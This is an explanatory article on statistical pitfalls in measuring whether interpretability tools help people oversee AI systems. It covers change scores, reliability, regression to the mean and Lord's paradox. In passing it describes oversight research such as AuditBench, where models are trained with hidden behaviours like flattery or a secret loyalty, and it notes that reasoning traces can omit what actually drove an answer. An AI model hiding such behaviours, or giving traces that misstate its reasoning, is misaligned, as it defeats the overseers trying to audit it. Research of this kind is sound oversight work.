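# Measuring whether interpretability tools improve human oversight decisions: statistical pitfalls and sound designs

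## What a study of an oversight tool measures

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI systems, especially neural networks, arrive at their outputs. Much of its practical promise lies in improving human oversight, since people who understand something of how a system works should be better at catching its mistakes. Researchers test this by giving people a tool, asking them to make decisions about an AI system and scoring those decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant improvement in decision quality from adding explanations to AI assistance. To interpret a result like this, or a more positive one, readers need to know what these studies compute.

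*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour creates risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight includes error detection, which means noticing that something is wrong and deciding whether to override the system. In a study, an oversight decision is a single judgement of this kind that researchers can score, such as accepting or rejecting an output, flagging it, or naming the defect in a model.

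Scoring oversight decisions requires a known right answer, which researchers often have to create. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted one error in each of 42 pieces of otherwise correct model reasoning and asked participants to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, so that an auditor's guess about the behaviour could be marked right or wrong. Asking people whether they like a tool is much easier but a poor substitute. Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or as subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text.

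### The tools

Feature attributions are the oldest of the tools in common use. In a simple example from *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a model sorts wines into two quality classes using five measurements, including alcohol, sulphates and pH. An attribution method such as LIME or SHAP gives each measurement a signed score for how strongly, and in which direction, it influenced a given prediction. The user sees these scores as a row of bars. Among 20 students asked to think aloud, all those who saw attributions ended up adding the bars in their heads, usually starting with the longest.

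Sparse autoencoder features come from inside the model. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in the news classifier that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) examine in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger set of units, which researchers call features. Theirs has 6,144, of which only 8 may be active for any one token. This limit leads many features to respond to a single recognisable subject. One is active on sports statistics, and the user sees snippets of text that activate it, along with the classifier's error rate on those texts. Other features have no clear meaning, and some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool complained about this.

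A written explanation is a justification of a language model's answer, written by the same model or another one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried a version that argues for the answer and a version that argues both for and against it.

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer. It may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking. Companies often show users a summary instead of the raw trace.

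All of these fall under the broad definition in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, where Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count any work that aims to explain or analyse an AI model as interpretability. They also want researchers to judge the field by the decisions it leads people to make that they would not have made otherwise. This last condition is hard for an experimenter, who has to find out what the reviewer would have decided without the tool.

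### One example and four layouts

Suppose that 40 reviewers judge 20 answers from a language model, and that 6 of the answers are faulty. A reviewer accepts or flags each answer and scores one point for each correct judgement. The tool is a reasoning trace next to the answer. Reviewers average 15 points without it and 16 with it, so the tool effect is one point in 20, or five percentage points. (A reviewer who accepts everything without reading it scores 14, which is worth remembering when a study reports 70% accuracy.)

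A person can judge an answer for the first time only once, either with the tool or without it. The score without the tool must therefore come from other people, from other answers or from a judgment the same person made before using the tool. The common study designs differ mainly in which of these they use.

When a study uses separate groups, the score without the tool comes from other people. The researchers randomly assign 20 reviewers to work with the tool and 20 to work without it, and everyone judges the same 20 answers. The tool effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores, with the tool minus without. Guo and colleagues likewise define the behavioural value of an explanation as the average causal effect of providing it. Palod and colleagues used this design with 25 people in each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers to hard science and mathematics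 problems, four of them wrong. Accuracy was 53.8% for people who saw only the answer and 60.4% for people who also saw the reasoning trace, a difference of 6.6 points. However, the second group also accepted more answers overall, and accuracy alone does not distinguish better judgement from a change in how readily people flag answers. Each reviewer has only one score, so this design cannot measure how much any individual improved.

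The second layout puts each of the 40 reviewers in both conditions. Each judges one set of ten answers with the tool and another set of ten without it, and each set contains three faulty answers. Half of the reviewers start with the tool, and the set judged with the tool alternates between reviewers, so that neither practice nor an easier set favours one condition. The researchers subtract each reviewer's score without the tool from their score with it, then average the 40 differences. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge eight mathematics answers without the model's justification and eight others with it. Accuracy was 83.6% without the justification and 80.9% with it.

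Radiologists sometimes reuse the cases as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read the brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, to let memory fade. In each session they read one set of scans with the AI's marks and another without them.

A study with more than two conditions has more than one difference to report, and the choice between them matters. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Decisions made with the chart were clearly fairer than decisions made alone. The improvement over the recommendation without the chart was marginal, and this is the comparison that isolates the chart's effect.

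In a sequential-reveal study, the baseline is the reviewer's own earlier judgement. A reviewer judges an answer, sees the trace, then judges the same answer again, and the researchers subtract first judgements from final ones. This is a version of what psychologists call the Judge-Advisor System, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as an initial prediction, advice and a final decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a step. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone (37.0% correct), answered again after seeing the AI's answer (49.8%) and once more after seeing an explanation (48.8%). Subtracting the first figure from the last gives a gain of 11.8 points for the AI's answer and the explanation together. Adding the explanation lowered accuracy by one point, a change too small to distinguish from no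 effect.

The weakness of sequential reveal is that making people commit to an answer first may change how they work. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people worked on brain teasers, and those who had to attempt an answer before consulting ChatGPT did better than those who had it from the start. The difference measured in a reveal study therefore may not carry over to a workplace where people have the tool open all along.

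The remaining layout, a prediction test before and after explanations, changes the task itself. The reviewer sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered version. In an example from Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car. The reviewer then gets the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

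P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′),

where P is the predictor, x the original question with its context, y the model's answer, x′ the altered version and e the explanation. Only e differs. The result is accuracy in the second phase minus accuracy in the first.

This test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict what a model will do. In the running example, the 40 reviewers would make 20 predictions before the explanations and 20 after. The six faulty answers would be treated like any others, because a reviewer earns a point for predicting a wrong answer just as for predicting a right one. Rawshan and colleagues treat this kind of prediction as a prerequisite for working well with an AI system, which seems reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users in practice must instead decide whether the answer in front of them is correct. A gain in simulatability is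 therefore indirect evidence about oversight.

### True score, error and reliability

Whatever the layout, a score out of 20 is partly luck. Classical test theory, the standard model in psychological testing, splits a person's observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E.

The true score T is the average the person would reach over endlessly many tests of the same kind. The error E is whatever is left over on this occasion: a lucky guess, a lapse of attention, an answer that happened to concern the reviewer's own field. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with true scores. It follows that the variances add up, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between people:

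reliability = Var(T) / Var(X).

In the running example, a reviewer without the tool who has a three-in-four chance of being right on each answer averages 15 points, with a variance from chance of 20 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 3.75. If this is the error variance for every reviewer, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (a variance of 2.25), then the observed variance is 6 and the reliability is 2.25 / 6, or about 0.38. Chance therefore accounts for well over half of the variance in the results table. With 80 similar answers, reliability would rise to about 0.71, because the variance from skill grows faster with the number of answers than the variance from chance.

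Reliability also depends on how much the people taking the test differ in skill. If all 40 reviewers were equally skilled, Var(T) would be zero and so would the reliability, but the group's average would be no harder to estimate. A measure that cannot rank reviewers can therefore still be good for comparing conditions.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The tool effect is how much the tool helps on average. Luck has a limited influence on the estimate of this effect because errors largely cancel across people. In the example, the error in one reviewer's score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and averaging over 40 reviewers reduces it to about 0.3.

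To find out whom the tool helps most, the researcher needs to compare its effects between kinds of reviewer, such as novices and experts. The aneurysm study recruited three radiologists at each of three levels of experience, which allows the comparison in principle, but three people are very few to represent a level. Sorting reviewers by their own baseline scores is convenient but can mislead. With a reliability of 0.38, reviewers who score 12 without the tool have an average true score of about 13.9, so on the next 20 answers their scores would rise by nearly two points on average even if the tool did nothing.

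An employer deciding who may review alone might ask how much one person improved with the tool. A reviewer might score 14 out of 20 without the tool and 17 out of 20 on comparable answers with it. The difference contains the error from both scores, and this combined error has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Such differences are often less reliable than either score. If the tool had no effect, about one reviewer in three would still score at least three points higher or lower with it. The same data could establish the average effect quite well but provide almost no information about how much this reviewer improved.

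People disagree over how to measure improvement partly because they have different questions in mind from among these three. There are five main views. Critics of change scores (a person's score with the tool minus their score without it) advise against them because subtraction compounds error. Defenders reply that a change score can be a sound measure of improvement, and that low reliability is often no reason to avoid it. Others divide the improvement by the largest improvement that the baseline left possible, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does for prediction tests with its Normalized Simulatability Gain. Guo and colleagues would compare the improvement with the most that an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the available information. Finally, some researchers replace the human participants with model reviewers. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, ran a language-model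 investigator 16 times on each of their 56 models for every set of tools.

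## The case against change scores

In *The Measurement of Growth* (1956), the psychometrician Frederic Lord objected to measuring improvement with change scores. He called subtraction the "commonsense" procedure and used a numerical example to show how badly it can perform. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, went further and concluded that researchers seldom have a good use for change scores, even after statistical correction. Their main complaint is that a change score depends systematically on the random error in the baseline, which is worse than ordinary noise because it creates patterns that look like findings.

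### How subtraction loses reliability

Let X be a reviewer's baseline score, Y the score with the tool and D = Y − X the change score. Suppose that both tests have the same variance σ² and the same reliability r, that their scores correlate at c, and that luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other. The variance of the change scores is then

Var(D) = σ² + σ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(1 − c).

Only part of this variance comes from real differences in how much people improved. Each true score has variance rσ². The covariance of the true scores is the same as that of the observed scores, cσ², because unrelated errors add nothing to it. The variance of true change is therefore

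Var(T_Y − T_X) = rσ² + rσ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(r − c),

and dividing this by the total gives the textbook formula:

reliability of D = (r − c) / (1 − c).

A longer formula covers tests with unequal variances. With r = 0.80 and c = 0.70, the reliability of the change scores is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. Suppose each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.80 is true variance and 0.20 is error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the true variance, because the two tests largely measure the same thing, and leaves 1.60 − 1.40 = 0.20. The error variances add up to 0.40, so two thirds of the variance in the change scores is error.

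A good baseline test measures the same skill as the later test, which raises c towards r and lowers the reliability of the change score. The formula gives a reliability of 0.60 at c = 0.50, but only 0.20 at c = 0.75. If the tool helps every reviewer by exactly the same amount, c equals r and the reliability is zero, so any ranking of the reviewers by improvement is due to chance.

Lord proposed estimating each person's true gain by regression on both scores. When the two scores have equal variance, this method pulls each observed change towards the group average, keeping only the reliable fraction of the deviation. If that fraction is 0.33 and reviewers gain one point on average, a reviewer who gains seven has an estimated true gain of 1 + 0.33 × 6, or about three points.

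### Why weak reviewers seem to gain most

Writing out the change score in full shows where the false patterns come from:

D = (T_Y − T_X) + E_Y − E_X.

The change score subtracts the baseline error E_X, so a reviewer who loses two points to bad luck on the baseline gets two extra points of apparent improvement. Good luck on the baseline reduces apparent improvement in the same way. The reviewers with low baseline scores include some who are weak and some who had bad luck, and that bad luck has no tendency to repeat. Their average therefore rises towards the overall average on the next test even if no one has improved, an effect called regression to the mean.

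*Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter on evaluating interventions, illustrates regression to the mean with dice. Ten people each throw a die ten times and add up the results. If everyone repeats this, the five with the lowest totals can expect to improve and the five with the highest can expect to get worse. The effect is smaller in tests of skill because luck is only part of the score. The chapter also simulates children who score more than one standard deviation below average on a first test and receive no treatment. On the retest, they averaged 1.27 standard deviations below the mean when the test had a reliability of 0.8, but only 0.16 below when it had a reliability of 0.2.

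This can easily turn into a finding that a tool "helps novices most". In the running example, reviewers average 15 points out of 20 without the tool, and the reliability is about 0.38. Suppose the tool adds one point to everybody's true score. If the researchers split the reviewers at the median baseline score, the lower half will average about 13.05 at baseline and the upper half about 16.95. Their true averages are closer together, at about 14.27 and 15.73, so with the tool the two halves should average about 15.27 and 16.73. The lower half appears to gain 2.2 points and the upper half appears to lose 0.2. The researchers would probably recommend the tool for novices and warn experts against it, although it helped both groups equally.

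Something very similar appears in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, by Etkin, Etkin and colleagues. In their study, 195 young adults read five passages, one without AI and four with different AI tools, and answered ten questions on each. Etkin and colleagues split the participants at the median score on the passage without AI, then used that same score as the baseline for measuring each tool's effect. All four tools appeared to help the low scorers and harm the high scorers, and the correlation between baseline and average benefit was −0.785. With the tutor chatbot, low scorers went from 44.9% to 56.2% and high scorers from 82.5% to 75.1%. Weighting these figures by group size shows that the overall average barely differed, at 68.8% without the chatbot and 68.2% with it.

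Etkin and colleagues preregistered this analysis, but preregistration does not prevent the problem. Their second analysis is more informative because it grouped people by college admission test scores from up to five years earlier, so luck on the passage without AI could no longer affect who counted as weak. Most of the effects disappeared. One chatbot, which questioned readers about the passage, still helped low scorers and people who had not taken an admission test. A summary that replaced the passage still hurt high scorers, which is plausible. However, these three results came from twelve comparisons, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

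The clearest demonstration comes from *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which analysed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. When the researchers calculated each radiologist's unassisted error and improvement with AI from the same full set of cases, each additional point of unassisted error went with about 0.31 points more improvement, a highly significant result. When they measured unassisted error on one set of patients and improvement on another, the slope was still positive but could not be distinguished from zero. They call the first association "hallucinated". A standard correction for measurement error raised the false slope to 0.36, because it assumes that measurement error in the baseline is unrelated to the outcome,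 and here the same error appears in both.

None of this means that tools never help weaker people most. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, describes several influential workplace experiments with that result and considers their findings robust. The claim needs a measure of weakness that does not share its errors with the measure of improvement, such as years of experience or a score on separate cases. A control group that takes both tests without the tool also works, because its low scorers regress to the mean as well. (Yu and colleagues tried years of experience too, and it did not predict who benefited from the AI.)

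A related mistake can occur when a study measures people three times. *Gain Scores and the Regression Fallacy* (Briggs, 2022) discusses an article that reported that the pupils who gained most during the school year lost most over the summer, and advised schools to watch the high gainers. The spring score is added in the first change and subtracted in the second, so a pupil who scores high by luck in spring shows a large gain and then a large loss. Briggs simulated pupils with no individual tendency to gain or lose, and the two changes still correlated at about −0.5. The article's author, Megan Kuhfeld, replied with simulated growth curves in which successive gains correlated positively. The correlation therefore isn't always negative, although Briggs thought her simulated data looked little like real test scores.

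The same structure arises in oversight research when participants answer alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, as in the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues. If a researcher found that the answer most helped the same people the explanation most harmed, they would have to rule out this artefact first.

### Two answers from one sitting

The textbook formula assumes that the errors in the two test scores are unrelated. Cronbach and Furby point out that this assumption often fails, for instance when both scores come from a single sitting or the same observer. They call such scores linked. In their model, each score contains some error of its own and some error from the test conditions, and linked scores share the second kind. This typically raises the correlation between the observed scores without any change in the true scores.

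For linked scores the reliability of the difference becomes

(r − c) / (1 − c*),

where c* is the correlation between the linked scores and c is still the correlation between scores that researchers obtained independently. If c* is 0.85 in the earlier example, the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, because the shared luck cancels in the subtraction. A researcher who mistakenly put 0.85 into the textbook formula would get −0.33, which is impossible for a share of variance.

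Sequential reveal links a reviewer's scores before and after the reveal by design. A reviewer who happens to know the subject of a question has that advantage both times, so subtracting the first score from the second removes it and makes the estimated change more precise. To find c, the researcher would have to correlate first judgements on one set of answers with final judgements on another.

Change scores are more precise, but the first judgement also influences the second. In a forecasting experiment with two AI advisers, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that participants kept roughly a third of the weight on their own initial forecast. At that weight, an initial error of nine units leaves an error of three units in the final forecast even when the advice is perfect. This influence shrinks the change that the researcher is trying to measure, so the shared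 error does not simply cancel when one judgement is subtracted from the other. The researcher cannot tell from the change scores alone how much larger the change would have been if people had seen the advice from the start.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed their minds on 70 of 10,560 findings, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. A change score from this group could not have exceeded 0.7 percentage points of accuracy in either direction, however good or bad the AI was.

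The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start followed it more, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged, against 65% in the other group. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The differences and the groups were small, and overall accuracy was nearly the same. Still, the results suggest that a reveal study measures the effect of offering a tool to people who have already decided. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier work and describes a similar trade-off, in which deciding first protects people from bad AI advice, but experts who decide first also make less use of good advice.

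### Lord's paradox

The baseline creates a different problem when people choose for themselves whether to use a tool, instead of being assigned at random. In *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), Lord advised researchers looking for causes of weight gain to hold initial weight constant. In *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (1965), he showed how this can go wrong. He imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effect of its dining-hall diet. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's has changed. One statistician subtracts the September weights from the June weights and finds no effect on either sex. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September, finds that the men weigh more in June, and concludes that the diet affects them differently.

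The two methods can even disagree about whether a tool helps or harms. Suppose a company offers its reviewers an explanation tool. Those who choose it averaged 16 points on a baseline test, and those who decline it averaged 12. On a second test, the first group averages 15 with the tool, and the second group again averages 12 without it. Within each group, reviewers who scored one point apart on the baseline test score an average of half a point apart on the second test.

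Subtraction gives a change of −1 for the tool users and 0 for the others, so the tool appears to cost a point. Adjustment for the baseline compares reviewers who started level, say at 14. Among tool users, such a reviewer can expect 15 − 0.5 × 2 = 14 on the second test. Among the others the figure is 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 13, so the tool appears to add a point. Both results come from one expression,

effect = (15 − 12) − b × (16 − 12),

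with b = 1 for subtraction and b = 0.5 for adjustment.

We cannot tell from the data which value of b is right, because that depends on how the tool users would have scored without the tool. Subtraction assumes that their average would have changed by the same amount as the other group's, and so stayed at 16. This is reasonable if the groups differ in lasting skill, as experts and novices do. An expert who scored 14 on the baseline probably had bad luck and would have recovered towards 16, while a novice with the same score probably had good luck.

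Adjusting for the baseline score assumes that two reviewers with the same baseline score would have done equally well without the tool, whichever group they were in. This holds if a manager assigned the tool based only on baseline scores. If motivation or experience also affected who took up the tool, and affects later scores too, both adjustment and change scores can give biased estimates.

In *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, Judea Pearl treats the original puzzle as a question about causal paths. A student's sex affects initial weight, which affects final weight, so holding initial weight constant removes part of the effect of sex. An oversight tool cannot affect a baseline score recorded before anyone used it. That score matters because it may have influenced the decision to use the tool, or may share causes with that decision. In *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated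 by Lord's Paradox*, Shiffrin reads Lord's paper as a warning against using covariance adjustment without a good reason, which seems a fair lesson for studies of volunteers.

Cronbach and Furby offer a partial repair, which replaces each baseline score with an estimate of the true score, pulled towards the average of the person's own group. In the example, if the baseline has a reliability of 0.5 within each group, this raises b to 1 and the adjusted result becomes −1, the same as subtraction gives. But they call the repair "no more than a palliative" because it cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Random assignment solves the problem by making the expected baseline difference zero, so that the choice of b does not affect the estimate on average.

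### What Cronbach and Furby recommend instead

For a randomised experiment, they advise using the final score as the outcome and the baseline as a covariate, together with anything else from before the experiment that predicts the final score. Nobody needs to calculate an individual change. If the correlation between baseline and final score is below 0.4, they think it is probably better to sort people into blocks of similar people before assigning them. When the slope relating final score to baseline differs between groups, they want researchers to report the two regression lines and treat the average effect as uninterpretable. This last point seems too strong for a tool that an employer must give to everyone or to no one, because the average effect is then what the employer needs to know.

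A study with only one group doesn't need individual change scores either, because the difference between the group's average scores before and after is already the best estimate of the average true change. But that difference is weak evidence of what caused the change. *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes children whose language comprehension improved after computer training, while an untrained group improved just as much, most likely through practice with the test.

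Cronbach and Furby advise researchers who want to know what kind of person benefits to relate the final score to the true baseline score and to attributes of interest, such as experience. They are equally sceptical of defining a psychological trait as a difference between scores. This concern applies to measures of reliance on AI that compare people's initial and final judgements, such as the one in *More Isn't Always Better*. Subtracting one judgement from the other gives them equal and opposite weights, and there is rarely evidence that this weighting is right. Analysing the two scores separately avoids assuming these weights.

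They accept a kind of gain score only for picking out individuals who did unusually well or badly. Even here they reject the raw difference, because it favours people with low baselines. They recommend the residual gain, which is the final score minus the score predicted from the baseline. Suppose reviewers in the running example average 15 without the tool and 16 with it, and each extra baseline point predicts 0.38 more points with the tool. A reviewer who goes from 14 to 17 finishes 1.4 points above a predicted score of about 15.6. A reviewer who goes from 17 to 18 finishes 1.2 points above a predicted score of about 16.8. The two did almost equally well relative to expectation, although their raw gains were three points and one point.

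An employer could use such figures to choose whom to look at more closely, preferably after adding other information to the prediction. Cronbach and Furby warn that it is very hard to rule out luck as the explanation for an unexpected gain. Their general distrust of change scores became widely accepted, but Zimmerman and a co-author later argued that the case for it rests on misleading assumptions about the values used in the reliability formula.

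## The defence of change scores

The formula that makes change scores look unreliable, (r − c) / (1 − c), applies only when the two tests have equal variances and equal reliabilities. In *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), Williams and Zimmerman object that textbook authors assumed these conditions for simplicity and then drew general conclusions. An effective intervention may help some people more than others, which changes the variance of the scores.

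David Rogosa and John Willett had made a similar case in 1983. In the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett summarises their article as a challenge to the "standard myth" that difference scores are "always unreliable". Rogosa's list of myths, on a Stanford University page, also includes the belief that residual change "cures what ails the difference score". He therefore disagrees with Cronbach and Furby, who recommended residual gains for picking out individuals.

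### When subtraction keeps its reliability

Let L be the standard deviation of the baseline scores divided by that of the final scores. With r_X and r_Y for the reliabilities of the two tests and c for the correlation between them, the general formula is

reliability of D = (L·r_X + r_Y/L − 2c) / (L + 1/L − 2c).

The numerator is the variance of true change and the denominator is the variance of observed change, each divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If L is 1 and the reliabilities are equal, the formula reduces to the textbook version.

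If the baseline and final tests have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 and their scores correlate at 0.70, the change scores have a reliability of 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50, at L = 1. If the final scores spread twice as widely as the baseline scores, so that L = 0.5, the reliability rises to (0.40 + 1.80 − 1.40) / (0.50 + 2.00 − 1.40) = 0.80 / 1.10, or 0.73. When both tests are equally reliable, L = 1 is the least favourable value, so the textbook tables show the worst case. Researchers can also create the worst case by accident if they convert each test to standard scores before subtracting, because this forces L to 1 whatever the real spreads were.

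Williams and Zimmerman also object that those tables typically raise the reliability of the tests while holding c fixed. Random error weakens correlations, so making the tests more reliable also raises c. If t is the correlation between the true scores, and the tests have equal variances and the same reliability r, then c = t × r and the reliability of the change scores is r(1 − t) / (1 − tr). With t = 0.20, improving the tests from a reliability of 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the change scores from about 0.26 to 0.71. Change scores are much less reliable when t is high. With t = 0.90, even tests with a reliability of 0.90 yield change scores with a reliability of only 0.47.

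In the running example, L is very unlikely to be as low as 0.5 unless the tool makes some reviewers much worse. The reviewers' scores without the tool have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so their scores with the tool would need a standard deviation of 4.9 points around an average of 16, on a test with a maximum score of 20. A low L is more likely in oversight studies where almost everyone fails without the tool, as might happen when auditors search a model for a hidden behaviour. Baseline scores then cluster near zero, and scores with the tool vary more. But as L approaches zero, the change score becomes the final score minus a near-constant, so its reliability approaches r_Y.

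Williams and Zimmerman concede that many gain scores are unreliable in practice, but they claim that algebra alone cannot establish this. A recent critique of difference scores, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, accepts the point but adds that well-made tests tend to produce the damaging case, in which c is high. Most oversight experiments probably do too, since people judge two similar sets of answers within a session or a few weeks. If the tool's benefit averages one point and has a standard deviation of one point across reviewers, the variance of true change is 1. The error variance is 7.5, so the reliability of the change scores is 0.12. With 80 answers in each condition instead of 20, it would be about 0.35.

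### Useless for ranking, good for averages

Another defence is that change scores do have low reliability, but that this doesn't matter for the tool effect. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, argued that the test of an average change is most powerful when the change scores have a reliability of zero. The running example shows how this counterintuitive claim works.

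Suppose all 40 reviewers work both with and without the tool, and it adds exactly one point to everyone's true score. The reliability of the change scores is zero. Their variance is 7.5, and the standard error of their average is √(7.5/40), or 0.43 points, so the average gain is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. Now suppose the tool still adds one point on average, but the benefit varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of two points. The reliability rises to 4 / 11.5, or 0.35. The standard error also rises, to 0.54, so the average gain is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. The chance of a statistically significant result falls from about 60% to about 45%, even though the change scores have become more reliable.

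In *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), Humphreys and Drasgow disputed the conclusion, objecting that the statistical model behind it rarely suits psychological data. In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, Overall replied that zero reliability was a deliberately extreme example, meant to counter a spreading belief that researchers should avoid difference scores in any form. He also stressed that the reliability of the original scores matters. A researcher cannot gain power by using a shorter or sloppier test, because this lowers reliability by adding error, whereas in the paradox reliability falls because people respond more alike.

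Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, point out that reliability depends on the ratio between true variance and error variance, while power depends on their sum. They construct two small sets of scores with the same total variance of 8.21. In the first set, most of the variance is error and the reliability is 0.096. In the second, the true and error variances are swapped and the reliability is 0.904. A test of the average has the same power in both. A low reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the size of the error.

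Psychologists have met the same problem in some of their best-known laboratory tasks. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven of these tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In one, the flanker task, people indicate which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows slow people down, and the usual score is the size of the slowdown. The slowdown appeared as expected, but in the first of their studies the score's reliability was only 0.40, compared with 0.74 for response times without conflict and 0.66 for response times with it. Experimenters value tasks like this because nearly everyone shows a similar effect, but that similarity makes the score poor at telling people apart.

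The same study also contains a real example of what Williams and Zimmerman had in mind. In the Navon task, people see a large letter made of small ones and have to name the small ones. They make few errors when the letters match and many more when they conflict. The error rates had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.80, and the difference between them had a reliability of 0.82, or 0.74 without one extreme participant. By a rough calculation from the published figures, error rates varied about five times as much on the conflicting trials as on the matching ones, which puts L near 0.2.

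It is unclear how common the paradox is. Krajcsi (2026) points out in *Reliability and statistical power* that studies reporting robust but unreliable effects have often used tasks with difference scores, so their sample of tasks may be biased.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows that reliability matters when comparing groups made up of different people, although some researchers have concluded that it is irrelevant to any group comparison. Measurement error widens the spread of scores, so the observed standardised difference (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. In the running example, a tool effect of one point equals 0.67 standard deviations of true skill but only 0.41 standard deviations of observed scores. The effect is one point either way, which is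 a good reason to report it in points as well.

### Change scores against covariate adjustment

Even if a change score can give a sound estimate of the tool effect, another analysis may give a more precise one. Consider a randomised study in which everyone takes a baseline test and only one group then gets the tool. The researcher can compare final scores alone, compare change scores, or compare final scores with the baseline as a covariate. All three amount to comparing Y − bX between the groups. The value of b is 0 if the researcher ignores the baseline and 1 for change scores, while covariate adjustment estimates b from the data. If both tests have the same variance, the error variance relative to final scores alone is

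1 + b² − 2bc,

which is smallest when b equals c. Putting in the three values of b gives the following figures.

| Analysis | Relative error variance | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change scores | 2(1 − c) | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Baseline as covariate | 1 − c² | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Change scores are less precise than ignoring the baseline whenever c is below 0.5, because they subtract the whole baseline score when each baseline point predicts less than half a point of the later score. Covariate adjustment is never less precise than either alternative, apart from a small loss of precision from estimating b. Its advantage over change scores is (1 − c)², which cannot be negative. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement* (2020) extends this result to tests with unequal variances.

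These figures determine how many participants a study needs. The formulas in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* multiply the required sample by 1 − c² when the analysis adjusts for the baseline as a covariate. If a study needs 100 reviewers per group with final scores alone, at c = 0.3 it needs 91 with covariate adjustment and 140 with change scores. At c = 0.7 it needs 51 and 60, respectively.

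The choice between change scores and covariate adjustment matters more when tests are short. With 20 answers and a reliability of 0.38, the baseline and final scores of untreated reviewers cannot be expected to correlate above 0.38. At that correlation, change scores have a relative error variance of about 1.25, against 0.86 for covariate adjustment, so an oversight study of this size loses precision by subtracting its baseline. With 80 answers, the ceiling on this correlation is about 0.71, and the error variances are much closer, at 0.59 for change scores and 0.50 for covariate adjustment.

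None of this applies when every reviewer works both with and without the tool, because the average within-person difference is then the obvious estimate of the tool's effect.

Even Overall, who defended change scores for decades, agrees that covariate adjustment is generally better in randomised experiments. He prefers change scores when the groups come from different populations. In simulations he ran with a colleague, covariate adjustment produced too many false positives in that situation and change scores did not. However, the simulations tested whether the existing gap between the groups had changed, which already assumes the conditions under which change scores give the right answer to Lord's paradox.

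### Whether reliability is the right standard

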